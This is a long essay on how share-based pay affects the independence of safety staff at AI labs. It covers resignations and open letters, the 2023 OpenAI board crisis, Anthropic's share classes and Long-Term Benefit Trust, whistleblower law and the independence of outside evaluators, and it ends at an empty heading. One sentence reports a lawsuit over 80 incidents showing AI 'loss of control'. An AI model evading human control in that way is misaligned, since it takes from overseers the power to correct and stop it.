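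Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Employees who sign a letter alongside their chief executive aren't opposing their employer, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would. Signing was probably safest at Anthropic, because its chief executive had signed too, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as willing to dissent as OpenAI's.

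Some people may have taken a risk by signing before they knew what their company would say. Google's signatories may have taken a slightly larger risk, since thezvi mentions endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. But senior people at Google DeepMind had also signed, including its vice-president for AI safety.

The wording also made the letter easy to sign. Fortune called it careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, said the letter played down the danger. Thezvi defended the vagueness because it let people sign whatever their views on how large the risk was or when to act. That probably brought in more signatures, but it makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer would do if their own lab refused to slow down.

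### Protests the employer didn't want

Earlier that year, Google was negotiating to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes organising a petition that about 250 colleagues signed. It asked Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed certain limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. More than 600 employees later signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified AI contracts. Google signed the deal anyway in April, and Turner resigned. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) records reports of his departure in July.

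Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a security director for Google's Android system. He may have missed some, but even 20 departures would equal about 3% of the number who signed the later letter. Signing an internal letter is much easier than resigning.

We can't tell from the size of that gap how much of it was due to pay. Many people object to one contract without thinking it worth giving up their job over, and others may have hoped to influence the next one. Turner suspected that inaction among senior figures was partly due to fear of the American government. He doesn't mention his own equity, but he says he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed.

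His plan assumed that Google wouldn't mind losing 100 ordinary research engineers but might change course to keep ten people it couldn't replace, or even just Dean. This view got some support in June, when shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed about 5% lower on the first trading day after Shazeer and Jumper had announced their exits. The Indian Express notes that the exits weren't the only cause.

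Turner also explained how money could defeat a group of senior employees who threatened to resign together. In his invented example, the company offers some of them a $15 million retention bonus. If a few accept, the rest no longer know who is committed, and each doubts that resigning alone would achieve anything. The company would only have to break up the group before the decision was final, so it wouldn't need to win over everyone or keep anyone for long.

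### Staff campaigns in the autumn

By October, researchers at OpenAI seemed to be having more success. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers there had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers had complicated an attempted deal with the Pentagon.

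OpenAI's spokesperson instead attributed the company's policies to how quickly its technology was advancing. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and a series of safety incidents. The staff campaigns may have mattered, but they coincided with strong outside pressure in the same direction.

Curi attributes the researchers' influence to the same shortage of talent that produced their enormous pay packages, so more money may not always mean less independence. A lab offers somebody $20 million to stay because losing them would hurt it badly, and for the same reason it will hesitate to dismiss them for criticising it. That person has a lot of unvested equity at stake but also has considerable bargaining power. A junior safety researcher may have several million dollars at stake and be much easier to replace.

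OpenAI also fired three employees on 1 October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes them as safety researchers accused of leaking details of risky experiments, and claims that the accusations now seem false. It isn't clear what evidence the blogger has for that opinion. Whether or not the firings were justified, they would have reminded colleagues that they could be dismissed too, and that dismissed employees normally lose their unvested shares.

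By then, some employees were trying to organise. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was supporting people who wanted to stay and press for changes. American labour law protects even two workers who act together over their working conditions. Employees who strike over a safety issue unrelated to those conditions can lose that protection, but the post argues that good researchers are so hard to replace that they hardly need it. This is plausible for a dozen famous scientists acting together, but much less so for one unknown employee.

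On 12 November, two unions applied to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, for a ballot on recognising them at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership if the effort succeeds, and that staff object to the company's military contracts. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. Liguori organised there for a year before she resigned. HR NEWS reports that she had decided petitions weren't enough and thought staff should have gone on strike.

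### The people nobody counts

Suppose 1,000 people at the labs are seriously worried about their employer's conduct. Ten resign and say why, 200 want to do the same but stay to keep their shares, and 790 stay because they sincerely believe they can do more good there. The public would see the same ten resignations if all 990 who remained had stayed out of that sincere belief.

A list of departures, even a complete one, can't show how strong golden handcuffs are, because it leaves out the people whose equity keeps them in their jobs. Some people who leave also say nothing in public, perhaps because they signed an agreement, want another job in the industry or dislike attention.

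The letter has the same problem. About 96% of the staff in the rough count didn't sign. Some disagreed, some may have feared their managers, and others may not have heard about it in time.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Giving up money is good evidence that somebody means what they say. Coxon could have written the same posts two months later and kept some Anthropic equity, so it is hard to argue that he was trying to profit from the company's shares. But his sacrifice doesn't make his forecast more accurate, because a sincere researcher can still misjudge how fast AI will improve or how well a competitor will behave.

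Employees who resign may also feel they are giving up less than outsiders think. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone before they can spend the money should value $1 million of shares at no more than $700,000. The most frightened employees therefore give up the least by their own estimate, so resigning is better evidence of how strongly they believe in the danger than of how much they are willing to lose.

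Keeping the money isn't evidence of insincerity either. An employee who waits for a grant to vest and then resigns may be as worried as Coxon, but have children to support or no OpenAI shares to fall back on.

### Leaving after vesting

Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". That would be true of most long-serving employees, whatever their motives. Someone whose shares vest monthly always leaves within about a month of a vesting date, and usually has other shares still unvested. The timing of a resignation therefore fits someone who waited for their money just as well as someone who left when they had had enough.

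Dean left Google a few months after it signed the Pentagon deal, but the timing alone doesn't show that he left in protest. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reports that he left to launch a start-up, with Google as one of its investors, and doesn't mention the deal as a reason.

Records for many employees could show whether some waited for their shares to vest before resigning or whether the timing was a coincidence. Suppose a lab's shares vest every three months and 90 safety researchers resign over several years. If they ignored the vesting dates, about 30 would leave in the month after one. If 50 did, some had probably waited, and the evidence for this would be stronger if those with the most money at stake were the most likely to leave in that month. Gong and colleagues used this approach at other companies. At labs where shares vest monthly,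 a study would have to look instead at departures after vesting cliffs, large bonus payments and tender offers.

They would also need the dates of events that might have caused alarm, such as the Pentagon deal. A rise in resignations straight after such an event, even among people about to receive a large payment, would suggest that their concerns outweighed the money. If resignations rose only after the next chance to sell shares, the money probably delayed them. Anthropic's large release of employee shares in early 2027 will be a chance to test this, particularly if the company counts safety staff separately.

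Employees who never leave have no resignation date to study, so it would take a confidential survey to learn whether they would resign if they could keep their unvested shares. The labs already have the resignation, vesting and sale dates, and could publish totals for large groups of staff without identifying anyone.

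## Do employees' shares affect who controls a lab?

Owning equity in the same company gives employees a common financial interest, which can make it easier for them to act together. A researcher who resigns alone loses unvested shares and rarely changes what the lab does. But if almost all the employees threaten to resign, the directors have to take the threat seriously, because the lab would be worth little without its staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together and helped to overturn a decision by the board that legally controlled the company.

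### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, while investors were preparing to buy equity from employees in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Altman had helped design this structure so that commercial pressure wouldn't determine how OpenAI built powerful AI.

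Three days later, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said it would hire Altman. Employees published a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was back by the 22nd, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The employees' profit units gave them no say in choosing directors, so their power came entirely from their threat to leave. Microsoft made that threat more believable by offering to match their pay, much as a make-whole grant would.

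Unvested equity normally discourages employees from leaving, but here it gave them a reason to threaten to leave. Suppose an employee had $2 million of units and thought the units would lose half their value without Altman. If the letter raised the chance of his return by 50 percentage points, it was worth $500,000 to that employee. The employee would have to resign only if the letter failed, and by then a mass departure would have made the units worth much less anyway.

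### Was it the money?

The timing of the sale is well documented, and TIME lists staff "who held valuable equity" among those who pressed for Altman's return. The sale went ahead after he came back. But none of this shows how many people signed to save the sale.

Employees had other reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation for a decision that might destroy the company. Anyone who hesitated also faced pressure once several hundred colleagues had signed, because a missing name was conspicuous and Altman might soon be back in charge.

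More than nine in ten employees signed, which left little room for people with large holdings to sign far more often than people with small ones. Such a difference would have suggested that money mattered. Recent recruits probably couldn't have sold much in the tender offer, which suggests the sale wasn't everyone's main reason for signing, though these recruits still had a stake in the company's value.

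The crisis also doesn't clearly show that OpenAI's employees put money before safety. Stokel-Walker writes that its precise causes remain contested, although an independent review found a breakdown in trust. OpenAI's summary of that review said Sam Altman's dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety. The employees defeated a board that was legally free to ignore profits, but they may not have thought they were choosing between profit and caution.

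### Who controls Anthropic?

That same week, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether this could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its governance, told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a similar crisis at the company.

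Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this isn't enough, because it lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust appoints four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, and the founders effectively control the other three seats.

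The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But it can replace the directors who make up the board's majority. If those directors removed Dario Amodei, the staff could still threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman.

Anthropic's S-1 sets out five classes of shares, which Financial Express and thezvi describe.

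| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
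| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | None |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can normally direct it, since each has one vote on how to use it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if they can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Employees' ordinary votes could then affect the result, but otherwise the founders can outvote everyone else.

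This control was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the filing and found that the first did not include the founders' share. Without it, Class A shareholders, including employees, would have had about twice the share of the vote on ordinary matters.

### Can founders and employees remove the Trust?

NPR reports that dissolving the Trust would require approval from all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block the dissolution, even though four founders can usually win an ordinary shareholder vote.

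Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights" in a dispute over safety. His example was an argument about whether to release a very advanced model or spend a couple of months on further tests. The founders and employees might not even have to hold a vote, since trustees who knew they could lose it might give way.

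NPR doesn't specify how each class of shares counts in that vote. If the founders' 50.1% counts in full, they could provide both approvals without the employees. Tallarita assumes in the warning that employees' votes matter, and thezvi also concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

Before the listing, investors held more of the power to override the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. According to Fortune, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

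One argument for such an override is that trustees can make mistakes, and a company with no way to remove them would be stuck with the consequences. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) argues that the guardians of Ben & Jerry's, who could overrule the ice cream maker's owner to protect the brand's social mission, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of that mission. Requiring the founders' consent makes it harder for outside investors to remove the Trust for financial reasons, but it leaves the decision with the founders, who own a great deal of equity themselves.

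### How many votes does $232 billion carry?

NPR also puts employees' combined equity at $232 billion and each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. It doesn't say whether the first figure includes the founders' stakes, but that figure probably leaves out shares they already own. At the listing price, the 2.8 billion shares that Anthropic had under option or promised as RSUs in September come to $232.4 billion, almost exactly NPR's total for employees.

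The estimate therefore appears to be the value of all options and RSUs, before subtracting what holders must pay to exercise the options. It would leave out shares that employees already own outright and nearly all the founders' wealth, which is mostly in ordinary shares. Financial Express lists 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs for each of the seven founders, worth about $1.6 billion altogether, or less than 1% of the total. The founders' whole stake after the offering was about 1.67 billion shares, worth $139 billion at the listing price.

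Options and RSUs don't carry votes until they become shares, so employees have much less voting power than their $232 billion of equity suggests. After the offering, each founder had about 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2% of the class, which implies a total of about 7.5 billion. If every option and RSU became a share and nobody sold any, the holders would have about 27% of the enlarged class. They would have less than 14% of the vote on general matters, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote. Their actual share would be lower, since employees often give up some shares to pay tax.

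In a vote by Class A alone, those employees and the founders would together have about 43% of the votes. They could win if enough other shareholders didn't vote, or if employees' existing shares made up the difference.

Class E could give employees more influence on the limited matters it covers. Thezvi reports that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. Employees who are giving away their wealth can therefore keep a say in the company, and they may care less about getting rich.

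But a pledge doesn't remove the financial interest in a high share price. An employee who has promised $5 million of shares to a malaria charity will want that gift to be worth more. If colleagues have pledged $5 billion to similar causes, a 10% fall in the price would cost those causes $500 million, compared with $500,000 from the employee's own gift. A generous employee could therefore feel more pressure to protect the price than their own holding suggests.

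### The company's case

Anthropic argues that its structure protects the mission from investors who care only about returns. In the filing, it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns that their decisions may conflict with the company's financial interests. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. A founder with a $20 billion stake would still keep $4 billion, but would be unlikely to need more money.

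At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. There is some evidence that it will keep that promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the Trust had helped Anthropic delay releasing its Mythos model for several months. He added that they did this when they felt ahead of their competitors. A delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic would be a much harder test of its governance structure.

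Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the design "deviously self-serving", according to The Business Times. But he was complaining about the rights of outside shareholders, and a structure can be bad for those shareholders while making the company more cautious.

Who the trustees are also matters. The Trust is meant to have five members, but Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in mid-2026 that it had only three, none of them specialists in keeping AI under human control. Trustees without that expertise might find it harder to resist hundreds of researchers who insisted a model was safe.

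### One employee's objection and a group's power

Owning shares may make a safety researcher less willing to report a problem, but it also gives employees collective power over the company. They could use that power to support caution, by refusing to help founders who saw the Trust as an obstacle, or to oppose it, by voting to remove trustees who wanted to delay a model.

Voting as a shareholder is also much less risky for an individual than reporting a concern. A researcher who keeps quiet about a worrying test to protect their shares could still vote to keep the Trust at almost no personal risk, since one person's votes are very unlikely to decide the outcome. Signing an open letter is riskier because managers and colleagues can see who signed.

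Employees' votes are more useful for defending the Trust than for making a lab cautious. Employees can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters or force the Trust's directors to delay a launch. To get a delay, they would have to persuade their leaders or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

That threat would be harder to organise than it was in 2023. OpenAI's employees expected that Altman's return would protect the value of their equity, so they had a financial reason as well as loyalty to support him. A delay that cut Anthropic's share price would cost its employees money, though they might still unite behind it, especially if they thought the model could ruin the company.

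### When the founders leave

The founders' special share can lapse if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days, after which a 450-day transition begins. Employees' Class E votes end when the special share does. The Trust would keep its right to appoint most of the board, and The Business Times reports that taking those seats away would then require 85% of all Class A shares.

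If employees together held more than 15% of Class A, they could block that by themselves. They would have about 27% if they turned all their options and RSUs into shares and kept them. If they sold half, they would have less than 14% and would need other shareholders' votes to save the Trust. Selling shares makes each employee more independent of the company but reduces employees' combined votes.

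## What could make safety staff less dependent on their employer's equity?

Safety staff who sell their shares no longer lose money when bad news lowers the price, but they still forfeit their unvested equity if they resign or the lab dismisses them. A remedy can reduce one of these pressures but leave the other unchanged or even increase it.

### Cash instead of shares

A lab could remove a safety researcher's stake in its share price by paying them in cash, or in a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies. If the researcher held $10 million in the lab's shares, a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $500,000. If the $10 million were in a fund with 2% of its money in the lab, the same fall would cost them $10,000. But the researcher would still fear dismissal if they had to wait years for the money.

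European Union banking rules apply a milder version of this idea. Banks must judge and pay risk managers and other control staff separately from the results of the businesses they oversee, but these staff can still receive the bank's shares. The American government is stricter and makes many officials sell investments that conflict with their duties. These officials can defer the tax on any gain by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but lab employees don't get that relief. Aspiriant's *Planning for What's Next at Anthropic*, a wealth adviser's brochure, warns that selling shares makes an employee less dependent on one company but may bring a tax bill.

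The largest labs can now afford to pay safety staff in cash instead of shares, which a young start-up could rarely do. Replacing $1 million a year in shares with cash for each of 300 safety staff would cost $300 million a year. OpenAI spent about $7 billion buying its employees' shares in August 2026 alone.

The best objection to cash pay is that safety staff would fall behind their colleagues in a boom. The hypothetical researcher's $4 million grant would be worth $12 million if the share price tripled, while a colleague paid in cash would still get $4 million. Good researchers might then avoid safety work. The lab could top up the cash whenever its shares rose, but that would give safety staff a stake in the share price again. It could instead match what rival labs pay for similar work, but it would then have to renegotiate pay often.

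### Faster vesting

Shorter vesting periods reduce what an employee forfeits by leaving. Suppose the lab had given the hypothetical researcher $1 million of shares each year, vesting over twelve months, instead of $4 million over four years. If the price was $200 when the lab made the second grant and $300 six months later, the researcher would then have $750,000 of unvested shares rather than $7.5 million. They would still have a stake in the share price until they sold their vested shares.

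Google shortened some of its vesting periods to three years and OpenAI removed its vesting cliff, but they did so to compete for researchers, not to make safety staff more independent. Shorter grants also cost employees money when the share price rises, because each new grant buys fewer shares. Faster vesting makes it easier for people to leave, too. Chief executives became much more likely to resign when their options vested early, and a lab would probably lose some safety staff to rivals as well as to universities.

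Annual grants also give managers more power, since the lab decides each year whether to renew them. A lab could punish a critic without dismissing them by offering a smaller grant. Setting renewals by a published formula would reduce this risk, though managers could still influence the performance rating used in it.

### Paying people who resign over safety

A more targeted remedy would let safety staff keep vesting for a while after resigning over a documented concern. Many large companies already let long-serving employees keep vesting after they retire. Executives' contracts often provide a related protection by treating a resignation as a dismissal if the company cuts the executive's pay or duties and doesn't reverse the cut after written notice. No frontier lab seems to have publicly offered anything similar for safety concerns.

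The scheme could adopt the written-notice requirement. A researcher would send their concern and the evidence to someone outside their management chain, and the lab would have 60 days to respond. A researcher who found the response inadequate could resign within 90 days and apply to a panel. If the panel accepted the claim, the researcher's shares would keep vesting on their original dates for another year.

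The hypothetical researcher would receive 10,000 more shares, worth $3 million at $300 each, so resigning to join a university would forfeit $4.5 million instead of $7.5 million. But those shares would lose value if the researcher's public warnings lowered the price. The lab could instead pay the researcher cash, valuing the shares at their average price in the month before the researcher first raised the concern.

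The lab's managers shouldn't judge these claims, because they may have approved the decision the researcher objected to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company, but its trustees may lack the technical expertise to judge them. An arbitrator chosen jointly by the lab and its staff might do better, with help from a technical adviser who owns no shares in any lab.

Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a panel that had to decide whether a researcher's concern was correct might spend years on each claim. It could instead decide whether the researcher had reasonable grounds for the concern and raised it before resigning. It would still be hard to decide which concerns should count. Jacob Coxon objected to where competition between labs was leading, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The panel would have rejected his claim if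 it considered only breaches of the lab's safety policy, but if it accepted general fears about the industry, it would have to accept almost any claim.

Some employees would use the scheme to get paid for a move they had already planned. Someone with an offer from a rival could write a memo raising safety concerns and resign a few months later. The lab could subtract any make-whole grant from the payment, or pay nothing to people who joined another frontier lab within a year. The second rule would exclude someone like Jan Leike, who left OpenAI over safety and went to Anthropic, but leavers like him are the easiest for a new employer to compensate.

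A lab could abuse the scheme too, for example by paying only those who agreed not to criticise the lab. This would recreate the pressure in OpenAI's withdrawn exit terms, so the payment would have to be made without requiring a promise of silence.

A harder problem is that the scheme would pay the most worried researchers to leave, and the lab might replace them with people who worried less. Also covering anyone the lab dismissed within a year of raising a concern would help, because worried researchers could stay and argue with less to fear. Paid resignations would also be less convincing to the public than Coxon's, which cost him all his Anthropic shares.

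### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Dario Amodei had described the pledge in an essay, and that employees had also pledged billions of dollars of shares. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and each founder can withdraw it, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

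UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic matches donations from longer-serving staff at three shares to one, and those from newer staff at one to one. The company had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch, cited in the same article, estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion.

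A pledge reduces what an employee personally gains from a high share price, but the charities still receive more if the price rises. Suppose the safety researcher pledges all $10 million of their shares and qualifies for the three-for-one match, so the charities can expect $40 million. If the researcher's report lowers the share price by 5%, the charities lose $2 million, four times what the researcher would have lost by keeping the shares. If the lab dismisses the researcher, the researcher forfeits $4 million of unvested shares and the charities lose $16 million, including the match.

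Pledging equity to charity could make it easier to justify staying quiet. A researcher might be ashamed to hide a worrying test result to pay for a bigger house, but less ashamed if the money would buy malaria nets. The pressure is probably strongest on the people who care most about the charities, and they are also the most likely to pledge everything.

Donated shares stop giving an employee a reason to care about the share price once the charity has sold them. Giving shares early to a charity that sells them quickly would therefore do more for independence than pledging to give later. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. But the non-profit still has an interest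 in the price of any shares it owns.

Anthropic has also created a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, about 850 million. The fund's holding may grow by two percentage points each time the company's valuation rises by more than half from the listing price, according to UA.News. At $83 a share, the fund would have about $71 billion. If the price rose by just over 50%, to above $124.50, its existing shares would be worth about $106 billion and two more percentage points would add roughly $42 billion, more than doubling the fund's value.

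TechCrunch reported, based on interviews with staff and institutions, that much of the employees' money will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The donations could pay for jobs outside the labs, and even for make-whole grants that let safety researchers afford to take them. But a researcher who leaves Anthropic for a non-profit funded by gifts of Anthropic shares still depends on Anthropic's share price. If the non-profit had a $20 million annual budget and got $12 million of it from new gifts of shares each year, it would lose $6 million a year if the share price halved.

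The group might also hesitate to criticise its donors' employer, although some donors might agree with the criticism. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main backers, went to prison for fraud. Safety groups could protect themselves by selling donated shares immediately and building reserves.

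### Asking candidates about the money

Anthropic reportedly asks interview candidates about its stock falling to zero. The question takes almost no effort to ask. It doesn't reduce either pressure, but it might help the company hire people who would feel them less.

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates would accept losing everything, and 27 of them say so. If 56 of the other 70 guess that this is the right answer and give it because they want the job, 83 people give Anthropic the right answer, but only 33% of them mean it. The interviewer has learned very little, since 30% of all the candidates would accept the loss.

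Even an honest answer may change, because a candidate has no Anthropic shares to lose during the interview but might have $10 million of them three years later. The question is also about how they would react if the company decided to stop, not whether they would raise an alarm that managers didn't want to hear. The candidate Fore quotes as admitting they would mind also said they wanted to remain ethical "while building a sustaining business", a view plenty of good safety researchers might share.

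Offering a choice of pay would be a better test. If a lab offered safety recruits either $1 million a year in shares or $800,000 in cash, those who chose cash would be accepting a lower amount. Some would do so to be independent and others because they were cautious or doubted that the shares would rise, but none of them would have a stake in the share price.

### What the law covers

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people against dismissal and do little for those who resign. Safety staff at American labs have more legal protection than they did when OpenAI's exit terms became public in 2024, but only for some kinds of report.

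| Law | Status in December 2026 | Reports it covers | Unvested equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | Not mentioned |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | Not mentioned, but victims of retaliation can seek full compensation under national law |
| US securities laws | In force | Possible securities violations | Back pay and other relief, which may include equity |
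| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025, with no sign that it has passed | AI security weaknesses, dangers and violations of federal law | Not mentioned, but it would provide double back pay and damages |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), argued that clear whistleblower protections could reveal information that developers don't publish. California's governor signed SB 53 three months later.

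The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it covers many safety staff but not every engineer who notices a problem. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, the federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report. If an employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

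SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A researcher who suspects a test was badly designed may not be able to show a danger of that size. The act lets courts award legal fees and order temporary relief. An order that kept a researcher in their job would also keep their shares vesting, but a researcher who lost the job might need to use other laws to recover the equity.

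The EU directive offers broader compensation, which can include lost future income. It helps few safety staff at frontier labs, because most of them work in the United States or Britain.

American securities law bans companies from blocking reports to the SEC and lets anyone who suffers retaliation for such a report seek reinstatement and double back pay. Anthropic's employees gained further protection when the company listed, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. If they suffer retaliation, the act entitles them to whatever relief would make them whole, which is a promising basis for claiming lost shares. A researcher who thought Anthropic was hiding a serious test result from investors might qualify. If the company had disclosed the result and launched the model anyway, there might be no fraud to report.

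The proposed federal act would close much of this gap by protecting reports about AI dangers whether or not investors had been misled. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

All these laws also leave it to the employee to sue a company that often has far more money. A researcher who sees a 50% chance of recovering $4 million of unvested shares in court still faces an expected loss of $2 million, and the case might take years. A researcher who resigns in protest usually has no claim unless the company had made the job intolerable.

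### Rewards for whistleblowers

Rewards can compensate employees for what they give up by reporting. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty their information leads to, perhaps the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. Money helped motivate 27% of the whistleblowers in their sample, even though rewards were rarely available. The SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

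They also recommend letting people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, which would make it harder for a company to know whom to dismiss. Only 13% of the whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity, but this probably understates demand, since the sample came from lists of famous cases.

A reward of 30% of the penalty would replace the hypothetical researcher's $7.5 million of unvested shares only if the penalty were at least $25 million. At 10%, the penalty would have to be at least $75 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, and the act doesn't offer rewards. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion of revenue. A 10% reward from that fine would be $150 million, but the EU has no reward scheme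 for these reports.

Larger penalties may be coming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case could show how large a penalty courts are willing to impose on a lab.

The strongest objection to rewards is that they are a share of a penalty, so employees get nothing for reporting something reckless that no law forbids. Rewards might also tempt employees to let a violation grow before reporting it, or to go straight to a regulator with problems that managers could have fixed in a day. Requiring prompt reporting would reduce the first risk. The second seems less serious, since half the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied went to somebody inside the organisation first.

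### Who pays the outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators could find dangers that employees are reluctant to report. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as voluntary commitments that include working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

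Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

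Anthropic seemed to agree with that principle earlier in 2026. The Decoder reports that the company proposed requiring large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that labs couldn't pick the most lenient. Assigning evaluators would remove their main reason to please a lab, which is the hope of being hired again. But the accord didn't create a regulator to run such a system.

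Evaluators could also pay for their work with their own money, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is discussing this with non-profits. Some of those non-profits may come to depend on gifts from Anthropic's staff. A group that received $10 million of Anthropic shares and kept them would have a direct investment in the company it was assessing, which the company's financial auditor wouldn't be allowed to have.

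OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It isn't clear who pays them. OpenAI could have ended up owning one of them. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Neither lab seems to have said whether embedded evaluators may own its shares. The ban on auditors owning their clients' shares would be a sensible starting point. It would be much cheaper to apply to evaluators than to safety staff, because evaluators don't rely on the lab's shares for most of their pay. Evaluators should also have to disclose who funds them. Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath mathematics test, had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score, according to The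 Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

### Can staff talk to the evaluators?

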